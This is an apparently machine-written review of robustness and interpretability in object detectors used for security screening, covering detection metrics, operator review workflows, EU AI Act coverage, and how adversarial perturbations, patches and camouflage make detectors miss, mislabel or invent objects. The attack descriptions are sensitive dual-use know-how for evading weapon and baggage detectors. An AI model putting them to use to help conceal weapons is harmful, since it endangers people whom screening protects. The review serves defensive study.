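# Adversarially robust and interpretable object detectors for security use

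## Detectors, attacks, explanations and operators

An object detector is a computer-vision model that takes an image and returns boxes locating the objects in it, each with a class label ("handgun", "person", "truck") and a confidence score. An image classifier only labels the image as a whole. Security organisations use detectors to look for weapons in X-ray images of baggage, people on surveillance cameras and vehicles in aerial photographs, and a human operator often decides what to do about a detection. Two lines of research address how far the operator can rely on the detector. Research on adversarial robustness deals with people who deliberately alter an image or an object to make the detector fail. Research on interpretability deals with reasons for a detection that the operator could check.

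### From image to alarm

When a school corridor camera captures someone holding a pistol, the detector receives the frame as a grid of pixel values. A neural network called the backbone turns that grid into feature maps, which are coarser grids of numbers that respond to edges and textures and, in the deeper layers, to parts of objects. These patterns are learned in training rather than chosen by hand.

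The detector then produces far more candidate boxes than there are objects. In a two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN, a region proposal network first marks regions that probably contain an object of any class, and a second stage classifies each region and adjusts its edges. A one-stage detector such as YOLO skips the proposals and predicts boxes and class scores directly from the feature maps. As *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) points out, both kinds of detector produce many scored candidates that still need filtering.

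*Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) represents each candidate as a list of numbers in three parts: the coordinates of the box, an objectness score (the probability that the box contains an object of any class) and a probability for every class. Faster R-CNN has no separate objectness score, but YOLO does. According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), YOLO scores a class by multiplying its probability, given that there is an object, by a box confidence that reflects both whether an object is present and how well the box fits it. A candidate with a box confidence of 0.9 and a handgun probability of 0.8 gets a handgun score of 0.72.

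The detector may now have a dozen nearly identical candidate boxes around the pistol. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. For each class, it keeps the highest-scoring box, discards every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. Some newer designs, such as DETR, predict the final set of boxes directly and do not need NMS.

A confidence threshold then removes the weak candidates, and any box that clears it becomes an alarm. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) places this step after NMS, while other accounts place it before. With ordinary NMS the order makes no difference, since a low-scoring box can only displace boxes that score even lower. A threshold of 0.5 is common practice, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Detection Framework for Enhanced Fire and Smoke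 Detection* (2025). A lower threshold finds more guns but also raises more false alarms. ZeroEyes, an American company that sells gun detection for security cameras, says it puts finding guns ahead of avoiding false positives because its analysts filter those out.

### Overlap, precision, recall and AP50

A predicted box is judged by how much it overlaps the true one. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box around the pistol is 90 pixels wide and 40 high, or 3,600 pixels, and the detector returns a box of the same size 30 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 60 × 40 = 2,400 pixels and together cover 3,600 + 3,600 − 2,400 = 4,800. The IoU is therefore 0.5, which just meets the usual threshold even though the box is off by a third of its width. NMS uses the same measure to decide which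 boxes are duplicates.

Once the IoU threshold is fixed, a detection that matches a true object is a true positive. Any other detection is a false positive, including a second box on an object that already has a matching box. An object with no matching detection is a false negative. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of objects that the detector finds. If a set of images contains 50 pistols and the detector returns 60 boxes, 40 of which match a pistol, its precision is 67% and its recall is 80%.

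Both figures change with the confidence threshold. Average precision avoids the need to choose a threshold by ranking all detections by confidence and measuring precision at each hit. Suppose there are three pistols, and the ranked detections are a hit, a hit, a false alarm and a hit. Precision at the three hits is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, and the average is about 0.92. AP50 is this average when an IoU of at least 0.5 counts as a match. The names vary between papers, which matters when comparing results. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses "mean average precision" (mAP) for an average over several IoU thresholds, whereas other authors use it for an average over classes at a single threshold.

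AP50, though, gives little idea of how well a detector will serve an operator, who works at one threshold and with rare targets. In *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022), airport screeners used a simulated explosives detection system that flagged 75% of the bombs and 9% of the images without one. Bombs appeared in 4.2% of the images, and the system was right about 90% of the time. Yet in 1,000 such images it would flag about 32 of the 42 bombs and 86 images without one, so a little more than one alarm in four would be genuine. That proportion is much lower at real checkpoints, because almost no bag holds a bomb. Partly because targets are so rare, airports project stored images of prohibited articles into the X-ray images of real bags, which raises the share of images with a target to between 2% and 4%.

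### Attacks and threat models

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to an image or a physical object, made so that a model gives a wrong output. Nguyen and colleagues describe the attacker as adding a perturbation δ to a clean image x, so that the detector's output for x + δ is no longer correct. To find δ, the attacker defines a loss, a number that is small when the detector fails in the desired way, and searches for the perturbation that minimises it. Many attacks do this by gradient steps. They compute how the loss responds to each pixel, shift the pixels slightly to lower it, reduce the total change to the permitted size if it has grown too large, and repeat.

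The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change an attacker may make, and its meaning depends on how the change is measured. Under the L∞ norm, ε limits the change to each pixel. A budget of 8/255 lets every pixel change by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps, which people rarely notice. Under the L2 norm, ε limits the overall magnitude of the change, and under L0 it limits the number of pixels that change. An attacker using an adversarial patch can put anything inside the patch, but its area is limited. A claim that a detector withstands attack is therefore incomplete without the measure and the budget.

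The budget is one part of the threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows, can change and wants. A white-box attacker has the architecture, the weights and the training procedure, and can compute gradients exactly. A black-box attacker has none of this, but can submit images and observe the returned boxes and scores, or build an attack on a substitute model and hope that it transfers to the real one. Grey-box cases lie in between, for instance when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. The threat model also covers whether the attacker knows the defence, and an attack designed around a known defence is called an adaptive attack. The attacker usually wants to hide an object, change its label or make the detector report one that is not there.

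Digital and physical attacks differ in what the attacker can change. A digital attack edits the pixels before they reach the model, which requires access to the camera feed, the scanner or the network behind it. A passenger with a suitcase has no such access and can only attack physically, by altering what goes into the bag. Physical attackers have much less control, because the pattern has to survive printing, changes of light and unpredictable camera angles. They commonly optimise it over many simulated versions of the scene at once, a technique called expectation over transformation. Of the 23 attacks on detectors that Nguyen and colleagues tabulate, only three have a physical version. Their survey concentrates on digital attacks, so the ratio overstates the imbalance in the field, but readers should still check whether an attack has been carried out with a real object.

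### Explanations, faithful and merely plausible

Researchers explain a model's output in two ways. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a finished model. For images, it is usually a saliency map, which is a heat map of the pixels that most influenced the output. D-RISE, by Petsiuk and colleagues, builds one by hiding random parts of the image and recording how the detection changes. A model that is interpretable by design computes its output through intermediate quantities that a person can read, such as a score for a named concept ("trigger guard") or the similarity to a stored example, so it needs no separate explanation method.

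Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, makes much the same distinction. For Leblanc, a predictor is interpretable to the extent that a given person can understand how it makes decisions from the predictor alone. This makes interpretability partly a matter of opinion, since two people may differ over the same predictor. Images are a hard case under this definition because Leblanc counts a person's income or number of cars as a meaningful feature but not a pixel, and a guard would learn almost nothing from even a very simple formula over a million pixels. Leblanc also writes that interpretability "yields clarity, not a guarantee", so a model that people understand may still be unreliable.

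(The phrase "black box" has several meanings in these literatures. A black-box attack is one made without knowledge of the model's insides, and D-RISE is a black-box explanation method in the similar sense that it uses only inputs and outputs. For Leblanc a black box is a predictor whose workings a person cannot follow, however much access that person has.)

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model used, and plausible if it looks right to the person reading it. It can easily be plausible without being faithful. Armenta reports in *ZeroEyes technology helps detect potential firearm threats*, written for the US Air Force, that the company's software uses the hand movements of the person holding the weapon as well as the weapon's shape. A heat map that highlighted only the barrel would satisfy most guards but leave out part of the basis for the alarm.

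Experiments also show that a saliency map can look plausible without reflecting what the model has learned. Leblanc reproduces one in which one classifier of handwritten digits was trained on the correct labels and another on random ones. The second had learned nothing about what a zero looks like, yet the two models' saliency maps looked alike, and a reader of either could easily have concluded that the model recognised the digit's shape. Other researchers scrambled the weights of trained models and found that the maps from some widely accepted methods hardly changed. Petsiuk and colleagues ran that test on D-RISE with object detectors, and its maps became unintelligible once the weights were random, as they should. Passing the test is only a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on the weights and still attribute the model's output to the wrong pixels.

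Even a faithful saliency map shows where the evidence is but not how the model used it. It resembles the estate agent's answer in an analogy that Leblanc repeats from earlier work. Asked how he arrived at a price, the agent points to the roof and the back yard but does not explain how either affected it. A post-hoc explanation that captured everything would have to be as complicated as the model itself, so any simpler explanation leaves something out.

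### Who sees what

Operators review a detector's output in one of two workflows. In alarm-only review, the operator sees only what the detector flags. Camera-based gun detection works this way because nobody could watch every feed. According to ZeroEyes' website, its software scans the customer's existing cameras. When it finds something, it displays an image in the company's monitoring centre with a green box around the supposed gun. An operator enhances the image, then either presses a "dispatch" button or marks the alarm as a false positive. The company says dispatch sends the alert to local staff and the police within three to five seconds.

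The reviewer does not have to work for the vendor. In Baltimore County, Maryland, which uses a rival system from Omnilert, the school system's own safety staff look at the flagged image and either validate the alert, which means calling the police, or cancel it. Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) stated that administrators and other staff also receive alerts and cancellations, but for awareness only. At Kenwood High School that year, the reviewers cancelled an alert within two minutes, but eleven minutes later the principal reported it to the school's police officer, and a patrol arrived.

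Operators who review only alarms see nothing when the detector misses a weapon. Omnilert's software was running at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 when a student shot and killed another student in the cafeteria. According to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026), the gun never came into view of a camera running the software, so there was no alert. No attack on the detector was involved, but a successful hiding attack would also leave the operator with no alert to review.

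In full review, the traditional arrangement for cabin baggage, the screener inspects every X-ray image and the detector adds cues. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, describe the version with explosives detection, in which a red frame marks an area that might contain explosive. The screener judges whether the alarm is correct and also searches the rest of the image for guns and knives, which the system does not detect. If the screener thinks the bag could contain a prohibited article, it goes to a colleague at secondary screening, who tests it for explosive traces or opens it. Some airports instead send every bag with an alarm straight to secondary screening, without the screener judging the alarm first.

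When a detector misses a gun in a bag, a screener still sees the X-ray image, but a gun missed on camera gets no such second check. That difference is shrinking. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) already allowed software to analyse an X-ray image in place of a screener. According to the manufacturer Smiths Detection in *Next major advance in checkpoint security*, screeners of hold baggage have for years reviewed only the images that raise an alarm. Cabin baggage is moving the same way, as the European Civil Aviation Conference now certifies detectors for prohibited items, and ECAC (2026) lists products from SeeTrue and Smiths as of 28 July. The trade magazine Passenger Terminal Today reports that the Smiths system is approved at Standard 1, the lowest of three planned levels, for workflows in which operators look only at bags that need intervention.

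The certification scheme guards against silent misses by requiring a share of random alarms, which send images to an operator whatever the detector found. This share falls as the standard rises, and Smiths Detection expects it to be 10% at Standard 3.

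## Why security detectors are asked to be both interpretable and robust

Human reviewers are there to catch a detector's mistakes, including the mistakes that an attacker causes. The argument for making security detectors both interpretable and robust starts from that job. It has four premises:

1. An operator needs reasons in order to overrule a detector.
2. An attacker who can manipulate a model can also manipulate the reasons computed from it.
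3. No defence stops every attack, so somebody must be able to recognise the failures that remain.
4. Both properties may depend on the model using the features that people use.

In *Why the Failure?*, a paper on machine learning for military coalitions, Tomsett and colleagues (2018) wanted models to be interpretable because military decision-makers must be able to justify their decisions. They also argued that interpretability and adversarial attacks are two aspects of the same problem, so work on either can inform the other. In *AI Enabling Technologies*, a survey from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Gadepally, Goodwin and colleagues (2019) grouped explanation and security against hostile manipulation under one heading, "robust or trusted AI". They also observed that the AI advances relevant to American defence had mostly come in fields where a person makes or supervises the decision.

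*Overcoming Adversarial Attacks for Human-in-the-Loop Applications* (McCoppin, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) is a short position paper about image analysts, funded by the US Air Force Research Laboratory. It raises questions and reports no experiment. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) is more sceptical about combining the goals. It considers five aims (fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and the measurement of uncertainty) and gives examples, for every pair, of work on each aim damaging the other. Cresswell concludes that developers cannot get a trustworthy system by adding one technique after another. However, Cresswell looked only for harmful interactions, so the paper shows that conflicts exist but not how large they are. Both papers take their examples mainly from classifiers.

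### Reasons for overruling an alarm

When a detector marks an object in a camera frame as a pistol, the operator can often tell whether it is one by looking at the image, as the reviewers in Baltimore County did. If the object is in plain view, a heat map over the barrel adds little to what the operator can already see.

A detector's reasons matter more when the operator cannot judge the image unaided. Explosives have no characteristic shape, so a screener who sees a red frame around a dense block may have no way to check independently whether the alarm is right. The same is true of a vehicle a few pixels wide in an aerial photograph. Cresswell says explanations help people who accept or reject predictions by hand, because they can compare the model's reasoning with their own expertise. An output of "explosive, 0.8" gives the screener no reasoning to assess, but if the system also reports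 that it reacted to the block's density, the screener can consider whether the block might be cheese.

A commander may also have to justify following or overruling the detector to people who never saw the image.

Explanations can also make people less inclined to overrule a detector. Cresswell points out that explaining a prediction the model is very uncertain about may give users false confidence and lead them to rely on it. The case for interpretable detectors therefore holds for images that are hard to judge and for decisions that someone must later defend, provided the explanation does not make a weak detection look strong.

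### Reasons that an attacker can change

A post-hoc explanation depends on the image as well as the model, so changing the image can change the explanation. Both position papers cite experiments on classifiers in which a small perturbation altered the explanation without changing the prediction. McCoppin and colleagues illustrate the danger with two versions of an attacked image. In one, the explanation map shows the attacker's target class, so an analyst could notice the attack. In the other, a further manipulation hides the target class from the map.

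The prediction stayed the same in those experiments, so a defence that only keeps predictions correct would not have prevented the manipulation. A detector meant to be both robust and interpretable therefore needs robust explanations as well as robust bounding boxes. Unstable explanations may also reduce users' trust. Cresswell notes that users may expect each prediction to have a single explanation, and unstable ones cast doubt on all the others.

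How much this matters depends on the threat model. An intruder in the video network could change a heat map by editing pixels. A passenger who can only pack a suitcase would need one physical object that both misleads the detector and distorts its explanation, at whatever angle and amid whatever clutter the scanner records. McCoppin and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have proposed explanations that resist manipulation, but consider the problem unsolved for analysts who look at unfamiliar classes or use traditional explanation methods.

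### Failures that get past the defence

Every defence relies on assumptions about the attacker, which the attacker is free to violate. A defence that has survived every test so far may still fail against a better attack. Cresswell points out that a failed attack on privacy does not show that a system is safe, and the same applies to tests of robustness.

Relying on a human operator to deal with the remaining failures assumes that the failures reach the operator and that the operator can recognise them. McCoppin and colleagues doubt that people can recognise them. They say users are generally unable to detect adversarial images and so rely on explanation maps, which an attacker can distort.

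They suggest addressing this by modeling human visual attention. Developers can record people's gaze, or ask volunteers to highlight the parts of an image that matter to their decision, and train a model to predict where a person would look. If an explanation map highlights a patch of carpet while the attention model predicts that people would look at a man's hands, the mismatch might indicate a manipulated image, though it could also come from an inconspicuous object class or a faulty model. However, McCoppin and colleagues cite work showing that attackers can fool attention models too.

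The same group has built a prototype in which users sort images into "poisoned" and "benign" using a classifier's explanation maps, while a second model learns from the users' choices. One question the group hopes to answer with it is whether more robust explanations improve human performance at all.

Other researchers had given the operator little attention. Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022) summarised 380 papers in *A.I. Robustness* and found three connections between explainability and robustness. Some researchers use explanations to make models more robust, some test how well explanation methods withstand perturbations, and some study whether robustness methods bring a model's features closer to those a person would expect. None of these addresses how an operator decides whether to believe an alarm. Tocchetti and colleagues call the lack of human-centred work a gap in the field.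 Their collection ends in July 2022, but the questions that McCoppin and colleagues left open a year later suggest that the gap had not closed.

A second type of sensor, a differently trained detector or a hand search of randomly chosen bags can also serve as the backstop. Each can catch what the first detector misses, and none requires the first detector to be interpretable or a person to read its explanations.

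### Features that people use

The most ambitious premise is that robustness and interpretability have a common cause, namely the features a detector relies on. If a detector recognises a pistol by its barrel, grip and trigger guard, an attacker must disguise those parts to hide the pistol, and a heat map that highlights them makes sense to a guard. If the detector relies instead on a faint texture that happened to be common in its training images of guns, an attacker could erase the texture without anyone noticing, and a faithful heat map would confuse the guard. Training the detector to use the parts instead of the texture would therefore improve both properties.

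Cresswell reports that adversarial training often makes the features of image classifiers easier for people to interpret. In other kinds of data, however, robust features do not correspond in this way to patterns that people can perceive, and adversarial training can make explanations less faithful. Results from photographs may not carry over to all security imagery. In a baggage X-ray, for example, colours represent materials rather than the appearance of objects.

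A detector restricted to features that people use also loses whatever it could have found in the rest of the image. This may matter little for guns, but it could remove most of the benefit of explosives detectors, because airports use them to find what screeners cannot easily see.

### What an explanation can repair

Whether a failure reaches the operator depends on the workflow, and a small calculation shows how much. All the numbers here are invented. Let *a* be the chance that the detector raises an alarm when a threat is present, and *h* the chance that the operator confirms such an alarm. Under alarm-only review the operator can stop a threat only if the detector flags it first, so the chance of stopping it is

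*a* × *h*.

With *a* = 0.9 and *h* = 0.9, the product *a* × *h* is 0.81. If a hiding attack cuts *a* to 0.2, the product drops to 0.18. A perfect operator, with *h* = 1, would raise it to only 0.20.

Under full review the operator also searches the images that the detector did not flag. Let *u* be the chance of finding a threat in such an image unaided. The chance of stopping the threat is then

*a* × *h* + (1 − *a*) × *u*.

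With *u* = 0.7, the attack reduces this from 0.88 to 0.74.

| Workflow | No attack (*a* = 0.9) | Hiding attack (*a* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm-only review, *h* = 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| Alarm-only review, perfect operator (*h* = 1) | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Full review, *h* = 0.9, *u* = 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Full review, *h* = 0.9, *u* = 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The last row shows results for operators who search less carefully when the detector raises no alarm. Full review still does far better than alarm-only review under attack, but much of its advantage depends on operators searching as carefully as they would without the detector.

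An explanation attached to an alarm can improve only *h*. During the hiding attack, raising *h* from 0.9 to 1 adds just 0.02 to the chance of stopping the threat, because four threats in five never produce an alarm to explain. A more resistant detector improves *a*. If a defence kept *a* at 0.6 during the attack, alarm-only review would stop 0.54 of threats instead of 0.18. The same defence would help much less under full review, raising the figure from 0.74 to 0.82, because the operator would have found many of those threats without an alarm. Robustness is therefore most valuable in alarm-only review, where explanations can do least about a missed threat.

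The random alarms in the European certification scheme for cabin baggage send operators some of the images that the detector did not flag. If operators see 10% of these images and search them as carefully as in full review, this adds 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.056 during the attack, which raises the total from 0.18 to about 0.24. The gain is small, but larger than a perfect operator would bring.

These formulas leave out some uses of explanations. Explanations may help an operator dismiss false alarms faster, which matters when most alarms are false. They may also help against an attacker who makes the detector report objects that are not there, because the operator sees those errors. Engineers can also use explanations to study why a detector missed a test weapon and then retrain it, which would raise *a* for later images.

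### The objection that people can see physical attacks

Many physical attacks, such as carrying a large printed pattern or mounting an odd panel on a truck's roof, look strange to anyone watching. If people can see the attack, a robust and interpretable detector might seem unnecessary.

The objection does not hold for camera systems with alarm-only review, where guards look at footage only after the detector raises an alarm. If the detector raises no alarm, a pattern that would look absurd to a guard can pass the camera unnoticed.

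It is stronger where a screener inspects every image. McCoppin and colleagues themselves build on the fact that adversarial images do not fool people the way they fool neural networks. In a hiding attack, the operator only has to recognise the weapon, not the attack. This is true even when a digital perturbation is too faint to see, because the gun is still visible in the image. The value of *u* hardly changes, and *u* accounts for 0.56 of the 0.74 in the worked example.

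People can see an object without understanding what it is, though. They may take a printed pattern on a shirt for fashion, and an unfamiliar shape in a suitcase may be hard to make out among overlapping chargers, shoes and toiletries in the X-ray image. Their resistance to adversarial images also doesn't help when they can't judge the object in the first place, as with many explosives. Where screeners review every image for guns and knives, the objection removes much of the case for explanations as a defence against hiding attacks, but it doesn't weaken the case for a robust detector wherever the detector decides which images a person sees.

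### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes both interpretability and robustness as goals in three articles on what it calls high-risk AI systems. A provider develops such a system and a deployer uses it. For a border camera, the provider might be a software company and the deployer a border police force.

In the European Commission's edition of the Act, *Article 13* comes closest to requiring interpretability. Providers must make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and users can expect, along with any foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information that explains its output, but only "where applicable". The article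 does not require every detector to produce a heat map or any other particular kind of explanation.

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's edition, covers human oversight. The people in charge of oversight must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, notice anomalies, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article directs oversight in particular at risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, which is close to the premise that someone must deal with what the defences let through.

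*Article 15* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's edition, covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that researchers use "robustness" for both adversarial and non-adversarial changes, such as images that differ from the training data because of a new camera. Article 15 treats the two in separate paragraphs. One requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and mentions backup plans as a means. The other, on cybersecurity, requires resilience against outsiders who exploit a system's vulnerabilities, with measures "where appropriate" against adversarial examples and model evasion. The article sets no perturbation budget or minimum score under attack, and leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks.

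None of the three articles expressly requires an explanation to withstand manipulation. A lawyer could argue that a heat map is one of the "outputs" that Article 15 protects against interference, but the text does not settle the matter.

A system may also comply with oversight rules on paper without being overseen effectively. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight is effective. For a security detector, a checklist could confirm that the operator has an override button. An experiment could send concealed test threats through the whole workflow, some of them with a hiding attack, and count how many the operators stop. Only the experiment would estimate the quantities in the calculation above. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for focusing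 on providers and not adequately addressing design and context as causes of the bias.

### Which security systems the Act covers

These duties apply only to high-risk systems, and many weapon detectors are not classed as high-risk. The police-use examples on the European Commission's *Law Enforcement* page place systems that detect weapons, suspicious parcels and other dangerous objects outside both the law-enforcement and the biometric categories. The same goes for systems that detect a posture suggesting that someone holds a weapon, as long as they do not identify the person. A weapon detector with added biometric capabilities could fall within the biometric category.

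The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* page classes a system as high-risk if it detects people at a border from towers, satellites or unmanned aircraft and its alerts trigger a patrol. A system that detects people hidden in vehicles is also high-risk if its alerts prompt a further check, even if it does not identify anyone. The classification depends on purpose, so a system that detects people at sea solely for search and rescue is not high-risk under this heading, even though it could use the same cameras and neural network. Systems that flag stolen vehicles at a crossing are not high-risk under this heading either.

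Remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, is high-risk as well. Article 14 also prohibits anyone from acting on an identification by these systems until two competent people have verified it separately. EU or national law can lift this rule for police, migration, asylum and border uses where it would be disproportionate.

Airport scanners come under separate aviation-security legislation, so the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply to baggage detectors indirectly. Article 102 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, provides that future technical specifications for AI in airport security equipment must take those requirements into account.

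Some of the early arguments were written for military systems, which the Act does not cover. *Article 2*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes AI systems in so far as organisations market or use them exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The word "exclusively" leaves room for dispute about a detector that both soldiers and police use. According to a contribution to the legal site Verfassungsblog, it is also hard to separate national security, which the Act excludes, from public security, which it does not exclude.

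Even systems covered by the Act do not have to comply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, it postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including law-enforcement systems, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, lists biometrics and migration among the fields with that date, and gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products already covered by EU product-safety law.

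## How attacks make a detector miss, mislabel or invent objects

Developers train a detector by adjusting the network's weights to lower a loss, which measures how far the detector's boxes and labels are from the correct ones. An attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the image to raise that loss. Except where noted, the results below come from undefended object detectors rather than classifiers.

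### The attacker's objective

Call the image x, the correct boxes and labels y, the detector's weights θ and the loss L. The attacker looks for the change δ that solves this problem:

maximise L(x + δ, θ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the perturbation budget. The search uses gradient steps as before, but the attacker now takes them to increase the detector's own loss.

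Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, divide the loss of a modern detector into three parts, which developers usually weight and add up:

L = L_cls + L_loc + L_obj

The loss term L_cls is large when a box has the wrong class, L_loc when its edges are in the wrong place, and L_obj when the detector is wrong about whether the box contains an object. For a box that contains an object, L_obj is −ln p, where p is the objectness score. If the detector gives a box around a pistol an objectness score of 0.9, L_obj is 0.11. A perturbation that lowers the score to 0.1 raises L_obj to 2.30.

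Raising all three parts at once makes some objects disappear, others change class and new ones appear, a result researchers call random output. An attacker who wants a particular failure targets particular scores instead.

To hide an object, the attacker lowers the objectness or class scores of the boxes that cover it. The handgun box in the earlier example scored 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Lowering its box confidence from 0.9 to 0.6 reduces the score to 0.48, so with a threshold of 0.5 the box no longer raises an alarm. The attacker must also push every other candidate box around the handgun below the threshold, because one box above it is enough to raise an alarm.

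To mislabel an object, the attacker picks a false label y_target and maximises the difference

L(x + δ, θ, y) − L(x + δ, θ, y_target),

which moves the prediction away from the true label and towards the false one. The box can stay where it was. If the system raises alarms only for weapons, however, a pistol relabelled as a phone is as invisible to the operator as a hidden one.

An attacker can make a detector invent objects by raising the scores of boxes that contain only background. The aim may be to cause false alarms or to slow the detector down. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) compares boxes in pairs, and if none overlap enough to be discarded, *n* boxes of one class need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, or almost 500,000 for 1,000 boxes. The PhantomSponges attack exploits this by filling the image with boxes that barely overlap, which could make a system that processes live video fall behind.

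### More places to attack, and more to suppress

An attacker has more to target in a detector than in a classifier, which produces only one list of class probabilities per image. A detector makes several kinds of prediction and then filters them, and Nguyen and colleagues found published attacks on almost every step.

In a two-stage detector, an attack can lower the scores in the region proposal network, so the second stage may never classify the region containing the object. Other attacks distort the box coordinates. One of them, Daedalus, shrinks boxes until they no longer overlap, so NMS keeps them all and the detector reports many closely packed objects that do not exist. ShiftAttack raises the confidence of candidate boxes that fit the object badly, so NMS keeps one of those and discards the box that fits well. If the remaining box overlaps the object too little, an evaluation would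 count the object as missed, although an operator would still see a box beside it.

A detector has more points of attack than a classifier, but it is not easier to fool in every way. Changing one label is enough to make a classifier fail, whereas hiding an object from a detector requires suppressing every good candidate detection of that object. Attacks on non-maximum suppression (NMS) are also irrelevant to designs such as DETR, which do not use it.

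An attacker can also mislead a detector by changing an object's surroundings. Each value in a detector's deeper feature maps depends on an area of the image called its receptive field, which can extend well beyond the object. This context usually helps, since a blurred shape on a road is more likely to be a car than a boat, but it also lets pixels outside the object influence its score. Winter and colleagues describe earlier work in which a patch that did not overlap an object still misled the detector about it. Nguyen and colleagues cite an experiment in which two-stage detectors were harder to attack than one-stage ones. They connect this with the two-stage models' smaller receptive fields.

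The context-aware attack CAA identifies objects that usually appear with the target and changes their labels too, so that the surroundings support the false label. Someone who checked only the pixels inside the target's box for tampering would miss part of the attack.

### What the attacker must control and what people notice

Whole-image perturbations change many pixels slightly and require digital access. Most must also be computed separately for each image. In tests by Winter and colleagues, three such attacks took between 17 and 84 seconds per image on one graphics card, while a camera monitoring people walking through an area needs two or three frames per second. A universal perturbation, which the attacker computes once and adds to every frame, avoids this delay but is generally weaker.

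People often fail to notice these perturbations, but the budget ε is a poor guide to whether a change will be visible. Winter and colleagues measured visibility with LPIPS, which compares two images using a trained network's internal features and agrees with human judgement better than pixel norms do. The OSFD attack changed no pixel by more than 7 of the 255 brightness steps, the lowest figure in their tests. Its LPIPS score was still 0.19, compared with 0.11 for the EBAD attack, which could change pixels by up to 10 steps. The researchers found changes hard to see below a score of about 0.2 and saw visible traces above 0.3. They call this a purely empirical observation and did not test it on viewers, and scores for the same attack varied widely from image to image.

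The symbol ε has different meanings in different papers. In EBAD it limits the total change to each pixel, but in CAA it limits only the change per step. In OSFD the final change was 7, although the nominal setting was 5.

Adversarial patches need less access, because an attacker can print a patch and control one area of the scene without access to the video network. However, the pattern is usually striking. Nguyen and colleagues consider patches easy for people to recognise and count this as a common weakness of the method, although some researchers have made patches that look like ordinary pictures.

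An attacker can also cover a whole garment or vehicle in an adversarial pattern. This requires control over the object's entire appearance, and the pattern has to work from any side the camera might see. According to *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), many earlier patterns are conspicuous, differ greatly from military camouflage or use colours that are hard to reproduce in real paints and fabrics. The paper's method limits the pattern to a fixed palette and a structure closer to existing camouflage. Its garment tests added the pattern to images of people digitally, so they do not show how well a printed garment would work.

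Researchers who call a pattern stealthy may mean only that it is less obvious than other attack patterns. In the human evaluation for *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026), participants compared vehicles altered by several methods and preferred the new method when choosing which vehicle's style best matched a reference area. This differs from a guard's task, which is to notice that a single vehicle looks odd without seeing alternatives.

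For baggage X-ray, researchers have shown a physical vulnerability in detectors of prohibited items, in a 2023 USENIX Security paper that *R-PGA* (2026) cites.

### Measured losses

Nguyen and colleagues ran published attacks on 5,000 everyday photographs from COCO, a standard collection. Each attack had ten rounds of optimisation, and whole-image attacks had a perturbation limit of 10/255. When the attacker had full access to Faster R-CNN, the random-output version of an attack family called TOG reduced average precision from 58.1% to 25.8%, a relative drop of 56%. TOG's hiding version reduced it by 31%. On YOLOv3, the hiding version reduced average precision by 39%, and the version that invents objects reduced it by 27%.

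Patches did less damage under the same limit on rounds. A patch called DPAttack reduced Faster R-CNN's average precision by 20%, and another, DPatch, reduced it by 6%. These results are weak evidence of what an attacker could do with a patch given more rounds, because DPatch normally needs at least 1,000.

An attack's settings can matter more than the choice of attack. EBAD, which aims to make detectors mislabel objects, reduced Faster R-CNN's performance by 23% in the study by Nguyen and colleagues. Winter and colleagues used a perturbation budget of 30/255, and EBAD reduced performance by at least 67%. They also used different photographs, so the budget does not account for the whole difference, but both percentages are hard to interpret without knowing the budget.

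A fall in average precision also does not show how many objects the detector missed. Suppose a detector finds all three pistols in a test set without a false alarm, which gives an average precision of 1. An attacker then makes it report two nonexistent guns with higher confidence scores than the real ones. Precision at the three correct detections is now 1/3, 2/4 and 3/5, so average precision drops to 0.48, although the detector still finds every pistol.

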